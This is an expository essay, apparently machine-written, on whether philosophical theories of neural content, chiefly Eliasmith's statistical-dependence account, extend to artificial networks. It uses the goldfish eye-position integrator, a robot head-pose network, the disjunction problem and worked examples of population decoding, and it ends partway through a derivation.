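# Whether a theory of neural content can apply to artificial systems

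## What it means to ask whether a theory of content transfers

A theory of neural content explains what makes a pattern of brain activity stand for something in the world, such as a dog, a colour or the position of a limb. Philosophers and neuroscientists have developed several such theories, mostly with animals in mind. Engineers now also talk of "representations" inside robots and artificial networks, and philosophers disagree about whether a theory made for neurons applies to those representations.

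In the goldfish hindbrain, about 40 neurons track the horizontal position of the eyes. A neuron's firing rate is the number of brief voltage pulses, called spikes, that it sends per second. In this group, the oculomotor integrator, firing rate is directly proportional to eye position (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014, *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*). The cells receive a copy of the command that sets the speed of the eyes and sum it over time, which gives a position. Their firing stays steady while the eyes rest, even without visual feedback, and provides the signal that holds the eyes in place. Gonçalves and colleagues tested the circuit in zebrafish, using light-sensitive proteins to silence or excite the cells on one side. Brief pulses of light moved the eyes toward the centre, and the shift persisted.

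In *An On-chip Spiking Neural Network for Estimation of the Head Pose*, Kreiser, Renner and colleagues (2020) built an artificial network that tracks where the head of a humanoid robot, the iCub, is pointing. The robot's cameras sit in its head. An artificial network is a set of simple computing units joined by connections of various strengths, called weights, and its activations are the numbers that the units produce for a given input. This network has layers of 200 units for sideways movement and for up-and-down movement. Each unit in a layer stands for one angle, and one unit is active at a time. In a typical setting, every half degree of commanded movement shifts the activity to the neighbouring unit, so 200 units cover 100 degrees. The network's only inputs are the motor commands and a camera signal that resets the estimate whenever a familiar dot pattern returns to the centre of view;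 it gets no readings from the joints.

The robot's network resembles the fish's because Kreiser and colleagues based it on the circuits insects use to track their heading. Unlike the fish's cells, which hold the eyes in place, the robot's estimate did not yet steer its gaze. *A Spiking Neural Network Emulating the Structure of the Oculomotor System* (Balachandar and Michmizos, 2020) describes another robot whose network does steer its gaze. The network copies the layout of the human eye-movement system and converts firing rates directly into motor positions. Without training, it made two cameras follow a laser dot, with typical errors of three to four degrees.

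Suppose something about the fish makes the firing of those 40 cells represent eye position. Does the same thing make the robot's activations represent where its cameras point?

### Representation, content and error

A representation, as the term is used here, is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. A road map illustrates the parts of a representation, though it is not internal to anything. The ink on the paper is the vehicle, the physical state that carries the content. The town and its river are the referents, the things the map is about. The content is the set of properties the map ascribes to them, such as that the river runs north of the town and has a bridge. If a flood has carried the bridge away, the map misrepresents the river, because it ascribes a property the river lacks.

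This definition of content comes from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, whose dissertation, *How Neurons Mean* (2000), gives the most explicit theory of neural content. In his example, someone thinks of the morning star and of the evening star without knowing that both are the planet Venus. The two thoughts have the same referent but different contents, because one ascribes to Venus the property of appearing in the morning and the other the property of appearing in the evening. Eliasmith thus distinguishes content from referent, whereas the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, like many philosophers, calls the represented thing itself the content.

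Neural states can fit the same scheme. On Eliasmith's reading, the cells that send signals from the eye to the brain ascribe a density of light to a spot on the retina. Error is just as ordinary, and the encyclopedia gives the examples of a scrub jay misled about where its food is hidden and a person who believes that a white wall is red.

A map, though, has its content only because people drew it and agree on how to read it. Philosophers call such content derived. Theories of mental content usually assume that thoughts don't depend on convention in this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains. A thought about percentages needs no convention to give it its meaning, unlike the sign "%". Kreiser and colleagues decided which unit in the robot would go with which angle, so a sceptic can say that the active unit has only derived content, whereas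 nobody assigned angles to the fish's cells. A theory that covers robots has to identify content that a state has for the robot itself, regardless of what its designers intended.

A theory of content must specify which states are representations and what each representation is about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats these as separate questions.

### Signs that cannot be wrong

Smoke in a forest means fire, and a thought can be about fire, but only the thought can be false. Grice (1957) gave the classic examples of this difference in *Meaning*. It is contradictory to say that a patient's spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles. A passenger can say, without contradiction, that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full and that the conductor who rang them is mistaken. Grice called the spots' meaning natural and the rings' meaning nonnatural.

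He explained the meaning of the rings by the intentions of the person who rings. That explanation doesn't help with neurons, because an intention is itself a state with content, and the theory is supposed to explain where content comes from.

Tree rings are a borderline case. A tree adds a ring in each normal year, so twelve rings indicate twelve years, but after severe droughts or fires the count may be too low, which looks like error. But nothing in the tree reads the rings, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, so the mistake seems to be made by the person who counts them.

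A state can correlate closely with something in the world without representing it. Neural firing that tracks eye position might be only a natural sign of eye position, as smoke is of fire. To treat the firing as a representation, a theory also needs a standard by which the firing could be wrong.

### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory of content, which holds that a state means whatever causes it, makes misrepresentation impossible. Suppose that dogs normally trigger a certain state in someone's brain, and that one evening a cat in poor light triggers it too. Anyone would call that a mistake. But cats are now among the state's causes, so on this theory the state means "dog or cat" and represents the cat correctly. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent error.

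Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement with an "or" in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. The obvious repair is to count only what triggers the state under normal conditions, in good light and at a short distance. This rules out the cat but not the image of the dog on the retina, which triggers the state under normal conditions just as reliably as the dog does. The theory therefore still doesn't explain why the state is about an animal and not about a patch of light inside the eye. The repair also requires a definition of normal conditions. If they are defined as "the conditions in which the state correctly indicates dogs", the theory assumes the content it was meant to explain. No repair has won general agreement.

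Measurements on the iCub illustrate the problem. Kreiser and colleagues compared the network's estimate with the joint sensor readings over two-minute runs. The root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, was 1.93 degrees sideways and 2.43 degrees up and down. Much of this came from inertia, since a real head cannot change speed the instant a command arrives. When they compared the estimate with an exact software sum of the same commands, the gap was only 0.58 degrees sideways and 0.31 degrees up and down.

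Which of these figures measures the network's error depends on what the active unit stands for. If it stands for the angle of the head, it is typically wrong by about two degrees, but if it stands for the total of the commands so far, it is nearly always right and the inertia of the head is irrelevant. Correlation alone would favour the commands, because the active unit matches them more closely. Kreiser and colleagues treat the angle of the head as the target, and the reset by the dot pattern makes most sense on that reading. But the reset concerns what the network does with the state, and there is no obvious reason to give it special weight in a theory based only on causes.

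Similar doubts apply to the fish. Its cells hold the eyes in place, so their firing might be closer to an order to keep the eyes there than to a report that the eyes are there. Many theorists accept that some representations are orders. Unlike a report, an order is wrong when the system should not follow it.

### Networks whose weights nobody chose

Kreiser and colleagues set most of the connections in their network by hand, whereas the developers of most current AI systems leave that to training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a process in which an algorithm runs the network on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Nobody specifies what the units should respond to. In a network for images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and later layers to faces or whole objects.

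A large language model is a network of this kind that processes text. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide written for the US Congress, describes such a model as generating text by predicting the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

The worry about borrowed content takes another form with such a model. No engineer decides which activation goes with which word or fact, so the content cannot come from a designer's assignments. But people wrote much of the model's training text, and people read its output, so a sceptic can still hold that any meaning there is belongs to those writers and readers.

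Machine learning researchers routinely call activations "representations". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as engineering language, in which a representation is an internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation. Philosophers usually also require that the state play the right role in the system and that something determine what it is about. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a collection of papers on representation in neuroscience and AI, find little agreement across these fields about what the word means. So a biologist and an engineer who both say that a network "represents" an angle may be making different claims.

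### Three claims under one word

Eliasmith started with brains for a practical reason. They are the only physical systems that everyone agrees have minds, so a theory of how they work is at least a partial theory of how physical things come to mean anything. He left open the possibility that "such a theory can be generalized to cover more than brains", but wrote in 2000 that there were no clear examples yet of interesting content in systems without neurons. Part of the present dispute is whether language models are now such an example.

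A theory can "transfer" in three senses, and an argument for one of them is easily taken for an argument for another.

*The same relation.* One claim is that the relation that makes the fish's neural firing represent eye position also holds between some of an artificial system's activations and things in the world. This relation might be causal or statistical, or it might depend on how the firing or activation came about. The two systems could differ in nearly everything else.

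*The same kinds of vehicle.* In the fish, the vehicle for position is the graded firing of the whole group, while in the iCub it is whichever single unit is active. Balachandar and Michmizos's network is closer to the brain's vehicles, with counterparts for several known types of cell. But copying the brain's wiring does not by itself show that the copied states have content. A difference in vehicles also does not show that an artificial system's states lack content, since ink and pixels can both carry a map.

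*Shared contents.* The fish's firing would ascribe a position to the fish's eyes, and the active unit would ascribe an angle to the robot's head. The referents differ, but the ascribed property, say ten degrees to the left, could be the same. Taken strictly, Eliasmith's definition prevents two representations from sharing all their content, even within one brain, because each ascribes the property of being represented by that very representation. In practice, "the same content" has to mean an overlap in the properties that matter for the purpose at hand.

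Two things can have the same content without getting it from the same relation. A road sign and a driver's thought may both represent the road ahead as icy, but convention gives the sign its content, and presumably something else gives the thought its content.

Similar structure does not prove shared content, as Landau and Keren argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This 2024 proposal holds that large AI models converge because they all approximate a single underlying reality. Its evidence comes from measuring how similar pairs of inputs are inside each model and comparing the results across models. These patterns of similarity agree more as models grow and improve. Landau and Keren accept that such results may show models organising information in similar ways, but the measurements do not establish what any given activation is about. For example, two models might both activate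 "dog" in response to a horse in bad light, and both would be wrong even though they agree.

Most of the philosophical argument is over the relation that gives a state its content. Eliasmith's account of neural content relies on causal and statistical relations, which on a broad reading could hold in any physical system. A second group bases content on a system's history, and holds that training can do for a network what evolution and learning do for an animal. On structural theories, content depends on a match between the relations among internal states and the relations among things in the world, whatever the states are made of. Stricter views hold that only living systems or agents can have contents of their own. Others treat content as a description that researchers are justified in using when it explains how a system succeeds or fails at a task. Even those who agree that artificial networks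 can have content may disagree about which parts carry it, and about how to distinguish a state that the network uses as a representation from one that merely contains a signal researchers can read.

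## Eliasmith's account of what neural states are about

Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, describes representation as a four-part relation in which a vehicle represents a content regarding a referent with respect to a system. In the goldfish, the vehicle is the firing of the integrator cells, the content is the eye position that the firing represents, the referent is the actual eye position, and the system is the fish's nervous system. Eliasmith takes the formula to hold for representation in general but applies it only to nervous systems.

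Eliasmith's dissertation began with a three-place relation between the vehicle, the content and the system. It treated the referent as a separate part of the theory, and the 2005 chapter added it to the formula. The three-place version resembles how engineers describe information, as something a channel carries with respect to a receiver. But Eliasmith takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske the point that information in this technical sense, like Grice's natural meaning, cannot be wrong. Because a representation can be wrong, the theory must identify what the representation is about separately from the properties it ascribes to that thing.

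Eliasmith thinks rival theories have problems because they merge a state's content with its referent. Causal theories treat the referent as the content, which makes error hard to explain. Conceptual role theories, on which a state gets its meaning from its links to other states in the same mind, have trouble explaining what makes a thought true or false of the world.

### Reading the world from the firing

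Neuroscientists usually find out what a neuron represents by showing an animal known stimuli and recording the responses. This gives the probability of each response given a stimulus. The animal, however, has only the firing and must work out from it what is probably there. Eliasmith argues that a theory of representation should attend to this reverse relation, the probability of each stimulus given a response.

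The probability of a neural response given a stimulus can look quite different from the probability of a stimulus given a response. H1, a blowfly neuron about four connections away from the light receptors, is sensitive to the velocity of things in view. Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek tethered a fly, recorded from H1 for a long period and measured how often each velocity occurred with each number of spikes. Both probabilities can be calculated from these frequencies. The best guess of the spike count from the velocity follows an S-shaped curve, whereas the best guess of the velocity from the spike count is nearly a straight line.

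Starting from the firing also allows for the possibility that a neuron misrepresents something. Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey a face turned by 30 degrees and reports that a neuron represents the face at that angle. The experimenter already knows the angle, so the reported angle cannot be wrong. An estimate from the firing alone might be 20 degrees, in which case the neuron misrepresents the angle.

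### Which cause is the referent

A neuron's firing has many causes and effects, and Eliasmith selects among them using what he calls the statistical dependence hypothesis. In its 2005 form, a vehicle's referent is the set of causes on which it depends most, statistically, across all stimulus conditions, excluding anything in the system's "computational description."

Two quantities are statistically dependent when knowing one changes the probabilities for the other. Eliasmith measures the strength of this dependence as mutual information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains mutual information informally as how much learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about the value of another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

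Suppose a unit is active for 90% of dogs and 10% of other things, and that dogs and other things are equally common. Before the unit's state is known, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a dog is present. If the unit is active, the chance of a dog is 90%, and if it is silent, 10%. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the unit carries about 0.53 bits about dogs. Now suppose the same unit is active for 60% of brown things and 40% of things that are not brown, and that the two groups are equally common. By the same calculation, the unit carries only about 0.03 bits about brownness, so of these two candidates the rule selects dogs.

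The referent must also be causally connected with the vehicle, which for Eliasmith means that energy passes between them. He imagines two people watching one cat. If their brains respond in the same way, the state of one brain may be more statistically dependent on the state of the other than on the cat. But the brains exchange no energy, so neither state is about the other, and both can be about the cat.

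Energy may flow in either direction between a neural state and its referent. The fish's integrator cells drive the eye muscles, so the position of the eyes is partly an effect of the cells' firing, but it still counts as the referent. The referent is therefore the same whether the firing indicates where the eyes are or signals the muscles to hold them there.

Neurons get most of their input from other neurons. A cell deep in the visual system probably depends more closely on the cells that feed it than on anything outside the skull, so without a further restriction, most neural states would be about other neurons. Eliasmith calls this a kind of solipsism. He avoids it by adding the rule that a state cannot be about causes inside the computational description, which is the account of how the system's parts encode, transform and pass on signals.

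The same restriction deals with a case in motor control. When someone reaches for a pen, the brain sends a command to the arm and a copy to a circuit called an emulator, which predicts the signals that will come back from the arm. The prediction is ready before the feedback arrives, so the brain can start slowing the hand early. The emulator's activity matches the returning signals more closely than it matches anything else, yet it seems odd to say that the activity is about those signals. Eliasmith cannot exclude them because they come after the emulator's activity, since that would also exclude the eye position that the fish's cells bring about. He excludes them because they are part of the brain's own computation, which leaves the position of the arm as the referent.

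Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that many theorists define computation as the processing of representations. On that definition, we have to know that two brain states are representations before we can tell whether they are computationally related, but the theory was supposed to establish that they are representations. Eliasmith can answer this objection for single neurons, because he describes them as signal-processing units without assuming what their signals mean. His answer is weaker for groups of neurons, because he identifies these partly by their content.

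The restriction may also exclude too much, because some neural states do seem to represent other states of the brain or body. Sebastián and Artiga raise this objection in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* about representations of representations, which are central to explanations of many cognitive abilities. Eliasmith allows one exception, in which someone watching a live scan of their own brain can think about a neural state on the screen, because the brain's own processing does not account for the match between the state and the thought. This exception does not cover ordinary reflection on one's own thoughts. The restriction also does not exclude nearer causes outside the body, such as light travelling to the eye, which may carry more information than the dog does.

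### Two ways to measure dependence

Eliasmith's dissertation contains two versions of mutual information. One is an average over all possible cases, like the 0.53 bits above. The other compares single events by dividing how often the unit is active for dogs by how often it is active overall.

Eliasmith uses the event ratio to deal with false alarms. A bird may benefit from treating many harmless things as cats. Suppose that one encounter in a hundred is with a cat, and that the bird's alarm state is active for 95% of cats and 60% of everything else. Fewer than 2% of alarms are correct. But the ratio is 1.57 for cats and just under 1 for other things, so the alarm is still about cats. He proves that this holds no matter how rare cats are, as long as a cat is more likely to trigger the alarm than a non-cat.

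The two measures can select different referents. If dogs make up 1% of things and the unit is active, as before, for 90% of dogs and 10% of the rest, the average drops to about 0.025 bits, because there is little uncertainty to remove about something so rare. If half of all things are furry, and the unit is active for 18% of furry things and 3.6% of the others, it carries an average of about 0.042 bits about fur. The unit is therefore about furry things by the average, but about dogs by the event ratio, which is 8.3 for dogs and 1.7 for furry things. The ratio has the opposite weakness of favouring narrow categories. If the unit were active for 95% of spaniels, the ratio would select spaniels over dogs. Which referent has "the highest statistical dependence" therefore varies with the measure chosen.

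### What the state ascribes to its referent

Eliasmith ties content to decoders, the weights or filters that recover a variable from neural firing. Researchers find a decoder by minimizing the difference between the recovered value and the real one over all inputs. The firing ascribes to its referent the properties that this decoder can recover. For instance, retinal cells respond to differences in brightness only within a certain range. No decoder can recover differences outside that range, so the cells cannot ascribe them.

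Researchers can usually decode several quantities from the same neural firing. For example, they can recover the square of an object's position from cells that carry the position itself. Eliasmith proposes that the cells represent the variable that all the other decoded quantities are functions of. If two variables are functions of each other, he prefers the one that belongs to a coherent and useful theory, and position is more useful to scientists than position squared. This is sensible, but it makes content depend partly on which quantities scientists find convenient, when the theory was meant to identify what a state means to the animal.

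In the dissertation, content also depends on use. Eliasmith considers all the transformations that lead to a vehicle or follow from it, and gives the most common ones the most weight. For example, the cells that hold the eyes in place carry content about eye position partly because they add up velocity signals, and partly because the muscles turn the cells' firing into an eye position.

Eliasmith's test case is a neural state that occurs whenever something blue is in view, but that the brain never uses to pick out blue things. The state is a natural sign of blue, as spots are of measles in Grice's example, and a scientist with an electrode could use it to detect blue. Eliasmith argues that it would still be odd to say that the state means "blue" to the animal, because meanings are supposed to help explain behaviour and this state doesn't affect behaviour.

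The state would represent blue under the least restrictive of the several concepts of representation in *Use and usability* (2026). Under that concept, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the state influences behaviour. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) is closer to Eliasmith in holding that high mutual information with something in the environment does not amount to representing it unless some state plays the right role in the system's processing. The definition in *Representation in large language models* would also exclude the blue state, because it requires the system to exploit the information in a way that supports its behaviour. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), theories of content increasingly combine information with use, because few people now expect either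 to be enough alone.

A researcher can compute a decoder for the blue state as easily as for any other state, so if the existence of a decoder were enough to give a state content, the blue state would have it. To exclude the blue state, Eliasmith must mean decoders that the system itself applies through the connections from earlier neurons to later ones. The abstract of the 2005 chapter supports this reading, since it refers to the decoders that define later transformations. In an artificial network, an activation that researchers can decode but the network ignores would have content if any decoder were enough, but not if the network had to apply the decoder itself.

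### How a state can be wrong

The rule so far covers all stimulus conditions together. For a single occasion, Eliasmith adds the corollary that the referent is the cause on which the vehicle depends most under the conditions at the time. The decoders stay the same across occasions. He calls content across all conditions "conceptual" and content on one occasion "occurrent".

Across all conditions, the blowfly's H1 neuron depends most on horizontal velocity. Suppose several still lights flash in quick succession, as on a theatre marquee, and the neuron fires as if something were moving. The referent is then the set of flashes, and the neuron's firing represents them as having a velocity they lack.

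Eliasmith treats the disjunction problem the same way. A cat seen in poor light may trigger a state that, across all conditions, depends most on dogs. On that occasion, however, the state depends most on the cat, so it is about the cat and wrongly ascribes to it the property of being a dog.

A critic might answer that the state depends even more closely on "dogs or this cat". Eliasmith replies that, across all conditions, this cat is associated with a different state, the one for cats. The critic could then try "dogs, or this cat in poor light". Eliasmith rejects that description because it includes a condition, and nobody can measure a dependence across all conditions on something limited to one.

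This last step is less secure than the rest. Cats do appear in poor light, and an observer can count how often the state occurs with them. To exclude them by rule, Eliasmith needs an independent way to separate a thing from the conditions in which it appears. He suggests that the conditions are the physical variables that relate the thing to the observer, such as distance, illumination and relative speed. He admits that small changes in these variables are hard to distinguish from small changes in the thing itself, and that nobody can gradually turn a real dog into a cat to see where the state changes. Researchers can make that gradual change in pictures, which are the only input many image networks receive.

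The reply also assumes that the person has a separate state for cats. Someone who cannot tell cats from dogs has a single state that depends on both, and Eliasmith accepts that this person makes no "personal" error in calling a cat a dog. The error is "social", because other people's states distinguish the two. He also allows for "absolute" error, in which everyone is wrong by the standard of some possible observer who is better equipped. An image network with one unit for both cats and dogs would likewise be wrong only by someone else's standard.

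On this theory, even a hallucination has a referent, which is whatever caused it, although nearly every property the hallucination ascribes to that cause, including its location, is wrong. A thought about unicorns is likewise about the pictures and films from which the thinker learned of them. This keeps the theory causal but makes it less plausible, since a child who wonders whether unicorns exist is not wondering whether pictures exist.

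Eliasmith also argues that representations are better or worse, rather than simply right or wrong. Someone who saw a black dog three minutes ago can say that it was black, and perhaps that it was a dark black, but if a questioner keeps producing colour swatches, the answers will eventually be wrong. If one wrong property were enough for misrepresentation, nobody would ever represent anything correctly. He borrows the terms "accuracy" and "precision" from measurement. Accuracy is nearness to the right value, and precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. Neurons have limited precision because each spike transmits only about three bits. Anyone who calls a representation "wrong" therefore has to justify a cut-off.

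If the iCub's network is about the angle of the head, its estimate is a fairly good representation, not simply a wrong one. The approach suits quantities like this, but it is harder to apply when a cat is mistaken for a dog, because there is no obvious scale for measuring the error.

### Usher's and Ryder's theories

The psychologist Marius Usher has a closely related theory, which requires two comparisons. Of the things that might trigger a state, its referent is the one that makes the state most likely. Of the states that the referent might trigger, this state is the best evidence that the referent is present. The second comparison explains why a state for mammals does not represent dogs, even if dogs trigger it more reliably than any other animal does, since an active dog state is better evidence that a dog is present.

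In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) argues that error is a normal result of sorting things by probability in a noisy brain. He opposes theories that treat error as a malfunction, in which a state fails to do what evolution selected it to do.

His target is the philosopher Dan Ryder, whose theory draws on SINBAD, a model of learning in the cortex. As Usher describes it, each cell in the model comes to respond to a group of properties that occur together, and so stands in for whatever makes them occur together. The whole network becomes an internal model with the same structure as its surroundings. Ryder holds that evolution favoured such networks because they predict well. On his view, a cell therefore represents the kind of thing it corresponds to, because that correspondence makes its predictions reliable.

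Usher admires the learning model but thinks the appeal to evolution is redundant. If a cell's initial random connections had been different, it might have come to respond to another kind of thing, and its predictions would have been just as useful. So the cell's function of predicting cannot explain why it represents one kind and not the other. This is a good argument against using evolution to determine what the cell represents. It is weaker against the claim that evolution supplies the standard for error, because a cell that is supposed to predict can fail to do so whatever it responds to.

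The two approaches give different results when a cell changes its role. Usher cites neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex that responded to cats after one round of training and to long-legged animals after another. On his theory, they now represent long-legged animals. On a theory based on history, they should probably still count as representing cats, since they responded to cats for longer. Defenders of such a theory could count only the latest training, but Usher argues that this would mean admitting that current responses fix content.

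### Frequent mistakes and shared referents

Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories like Eliasmith's and Usher's allow for occasional errors but not for some very common ones. The dronefly is a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator's brain state is active for 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies, and droneflies outnumber bees by three to two. The state then occurs more often with droneflies, and both insects make it equally likely, so the rule cannot select bees. If bees evolved to look less like typical bees, the rule would select droneflies. Yet unless the state means "bee" or "dangerous animal", it is hard to explain why the predator does not eat the harmless droneflies.

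They add that such theories make content depend on how common things are, so killing some bees could change what a predator's state means. This objection is fair to raise against average information, as the example of the rare dogs shows. The event ratio avoids it because it ranks bees and droneflies only by how readily each triggers the state, but neither measure solves the problem of the mimic.

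Eliasmith could reply by using his distinction between referent and content. Artiga and Sebastián do not consider this reply because what they call "content" is his referent. The state could be about the dronefly in front of the predator, while the avoidance that follows adds "dangerous" to the content. The predator would then be wrong about droneflies nearly every time, which is the right result. But this reply depends on how the predator uses the state and hardly at all on statistical dependence. It also needs an account of why avoiding something amounts to ascribing danger to it. Giving this reply therefore means partly accepting their conclusion that a theory of content needs something like function in addition to information.

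Another of their objections concerns duplicates. If one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both track a moving object, one will usually be slightly better evidence of its path. Usher compares states with each other, so on his account only that network represents the path, although some psychologists hold that this kind of redundancy improves attention and learning. The objection doesn't seem to apply to Eliasmith's rule, which compares causes for one vehicle at a time. But his reply to the disjunction problem in the 2005 chapter also compares states. He says the dog state cannot have this cat as its referent across all conditions, because the cat state depends more on the cat than the dog state does. If that principle held generally, then of the fish's 40 cells, considered individually, only the one that depends most on eye position could have it as its referent.

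The rule has similar trouble with states that stand for several things. Some pairs of colours reflect different mixtures of wavelengths but affect the eye's three types of cone cell identically. A brain state that both colours produce should stand for either, but if one produces it slightly more often, under the rule it stands for that one alone. A looser rule could let a state stand for both causes when they are nearly tied. But as Artiga and Sebastián point out, the predator's state would then mean "bee or dronefly", and its mistakes would again no longer count as mistakes.

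Finally, they argue that statistical dependence cannot explain why a state is a representation at all, since anything with causes and effects carries information about them. This would defeat a theory that relied on information alone, but Eliasmith also requires that a state be used, which is why he denies that the unused blue state has content. However, he never specifies how much use is enough. Nearly every neuron affects some other neuron, so if any effect counts as use, the requirement excludes almost nothing.

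## How weighted sums turn neuron activity into higher-level representations

Because neurons are noisy, the firing of one integrator cell indicates only roughly where a goldfish's eyes are pointing. The whole group indicates this much more accurately. Eliasmith calls a single neuron a basic vehicle, since it is the smallest functional unit of the nervous system. He calls a variable that many neurons carry together, such as eye position, a higher-order vehicle. He calculates the variable by multiplying each neuron's activity by a weight and adding the results.

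He takes his terms from communications engineering. Encoding, the counterpart of decoding, turns a quantity in the world into neural activity. In a noisy system, the best decoder usually isn't the exact reverse of the encoder. If a telephone line adds a high-pitched hiss to a voice, exactly reversing the encoding returns the voice with the hiss. A filter that removes most of the high frequencies also removes a little of the voice, but the result is closer to the original.

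### Decoding a single neuron

A cricket has two thin appendages, called cerci, at the rear of its abdomen. Each is about a centimetre long and has 500 to 750 fine hairs, according to *A Model of Filiform Hair Distribution on the Cricket Cercus*. Every hair has its own receptor neuron, which responds when moving air bends the hair. Crickets depend on these hairs to detect predators, mates and rivals.

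Eliasmith shows how decoding works with a 1992 experiment in which David Warland and colleagues moved one hair mechanically and recorded the spikes of its neuron. They knew exactly how the hair was moving and wanted to find out how much of the movement they could reconstruct from the spikes alone. In *Reading a Neural Code*, Bialek, Rieke and colleagues recommend working back from the spikes because, as Eliasmith also argues, the animal has nothing else to go on.

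The decoder is a filter, a short curve h(t) that roughly describes how the hair tends to move around the time of a spike. To decode, the researchers put a copy of the curve at each spike and add up the copies:

xₑₛₜ(t) = Σₘ h(t − tₘ)

Here tₘ is the time of the mth spike, and xₑₛₜ is the estimate of the movement. The decoding is linear, which means every spike adds the same curve regardless of the other spikes. Finding the right curve requires a large random sample of movements, because the curve has to fit all of them on average.

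The estimate followed the real movement closely, and the spikes carried about 300 bits per second. That is enough to pick out one of about 10⁹⁰ possible signals in a second, or to tell two signals apart about every three milliseconds. *Coding efficiency and information rates in sensory neurons* puts rates measured this way within a factor of two of the maximum such spike trains could carry. A later study of the cricket's receptors, *Information theoretic analysis of dynamical encoding by filiform mechanoreceptors*, found lower rates of 75 to 220 bits per second, also with linear decoding.

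The rate limits what the neuron can represent but does not determine what it represents. As Eliasmith notes, a code that inverted every signal would have the same rate.

It is surprising that such a simple decoder works, since a neuron's response to its input is far from linear. But it misses some of the information in closely spaced spikes. Aldworth, Dimitrov and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal Encoding in a Nervous System*, recorded from 40 of the cells that collect the receptors' signals while they played random air currents to the crickets. When two spikes came within 8 milliseconds of each other, a decoder that treated the pair as a unit predicted the air current better than the sum of two separate curves did.

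The experiment also does not show that the cricket decodes anything in this way. Eliasmith, in *Computational neuroscience*, concedes that it is unclear how a researcher's ability to decode a spike train relates to how the animal uses it. The best filters use spikes that come after the moment being decoded, so an animal would have to wait for them. He suggests that the brief current each spike produces in the next neuron is a more realistic filter. These currents also overlap and add up. They lose some information, but extra neurons can make up for the loss.

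### Decoding many neurons together

For a group of neurons, it is easier to leave out the timing of spikes at first and use firing rates. Each neuron i has a response function aᵢ(x), the rule that gives its activity for each value of the variable x. Real response functions may be nearly straight lines, bell-shaped curves or curves with several peaks. The decoder gives each neuron a weight kᵢ:

xₑₛₜ = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) kᵢ

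The best weights minimize the average squared difference between xₑₛₜ and x. To include spike timing again, Eliasmith combines each neuron's weight with a filter like the cricket's, so each spike adds a curve whose size and shape depend on the neuron that fired.

For example, let x be the horizontal position of an eye, from −1 at the far left to 1 at the far right. One unit's activity rises as the eye moves right, a₁ = (1 + x)/2, and another's falls, a₂ = (1 − x)/2. A weighted sum with weights 1 and −1 gives the eye's position, because a₁ − a₂ = x. When the eye is at 0.2, the activities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the difference is 0.2.

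Without noise, the second unit would be almost redundant, since either unit's activity alone determines the position. But suppose each unit's activity fluctuates independently by about 0.1. The estimate then has a typical error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. With 100 copies of each unit and weights of 1/100 and −1/100, most of the fluctuations cancel, and the error falls to about 0.014.

Noise also changes the best weights. For the two single units, the best weights are about 0.94 and −0.94. These pull every estimate slightly toward the centre and reduce the error from 0.141 to 0.137. The best decoder is therefore not the exact reverse of the encoding, as with the telephone.

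Because noise is random, Eliasmith expects it to cancel as populations grow, but it does so only if the neurons fluctuate independently. *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026), an analysis of recordings from mouse visual cortex, notes that shared fluctuations can limit a population code when they resemble the changes that a stimulus produces. In the example, the subtraction removes a fluctuation that raises all 200 units equally, but not one that raises the first hundred and lowers the second hundred. The latter looks exactly like a movement of the eye, and adding more copies does not remove it.

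### Computing with the same activity

A different set of weights on the same units can give a function of x instead of x itself. This is how Eliasmith explains transformations, the computations that turn one representation into another.

However, the two units in the example cannot give x². Their activities are straight lines in x, so any weighted sum of them is also a straight line. The straight line that best fits x² over this range is the constant 1/3, with a root-mean-square error of 0.30. This estimate is useless because it is the same for every position, and adding more copies of the units would not improve it.

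Suppose we add two more units. The first, a₃ = max(0, x), is silent when the eye is left of centre, and its activity rises steadily as the eye moves right. The second, a₄ = max(0, −x), is its mirror image. Their sum is |x|, the eye's distance from the centre. The best estimate of x² becomes |x| − 1/6, and the error falls to 0.075. Adding units that start to respond at other positions would reduce the error further. A weighted sum can approximate x² in this way only if some of the units have curved or bent responses.

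Eliasmith and the neuroscientist Charles Anderson later developed these methods into the Neural Engineering Framework, which other researchers use to build models. *Passive nonlinear dendritic interactions as a general computational resource* (2019) illustrates the framework with ten simulated neurons. One weighted sum of their activity recovers x, and another approximates 2x² − 1 well.

*Memristors for the Curious Outsiders* (2018), a survey of electronic components that can imitate connections between neurons, warns that the framework risks moving all the computation into the decoders, so that the neurons contribute little or even get in the way. The example partly answers this concern, because no decoder could have recovered x² from the first two units. Eliasmith also attributes most of the computation to the nonlinear responses. The warning still matters for content, because if the weights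 perform much of the computation and a researcher chooses them, the content may also come from the researcher.

### From decoders to connections

In a real brain, the receiving neurons get only the activity of the sending neurons, through connections of various strengths. No separate step computes xₑₛₜ between the two groups, so Eliasmith shows how to absorb the decoder into the connections.

Suppose receiving neuron j is to respond to a variable y by the rule

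bⱼ = F[αⱼ y + βⱼ]

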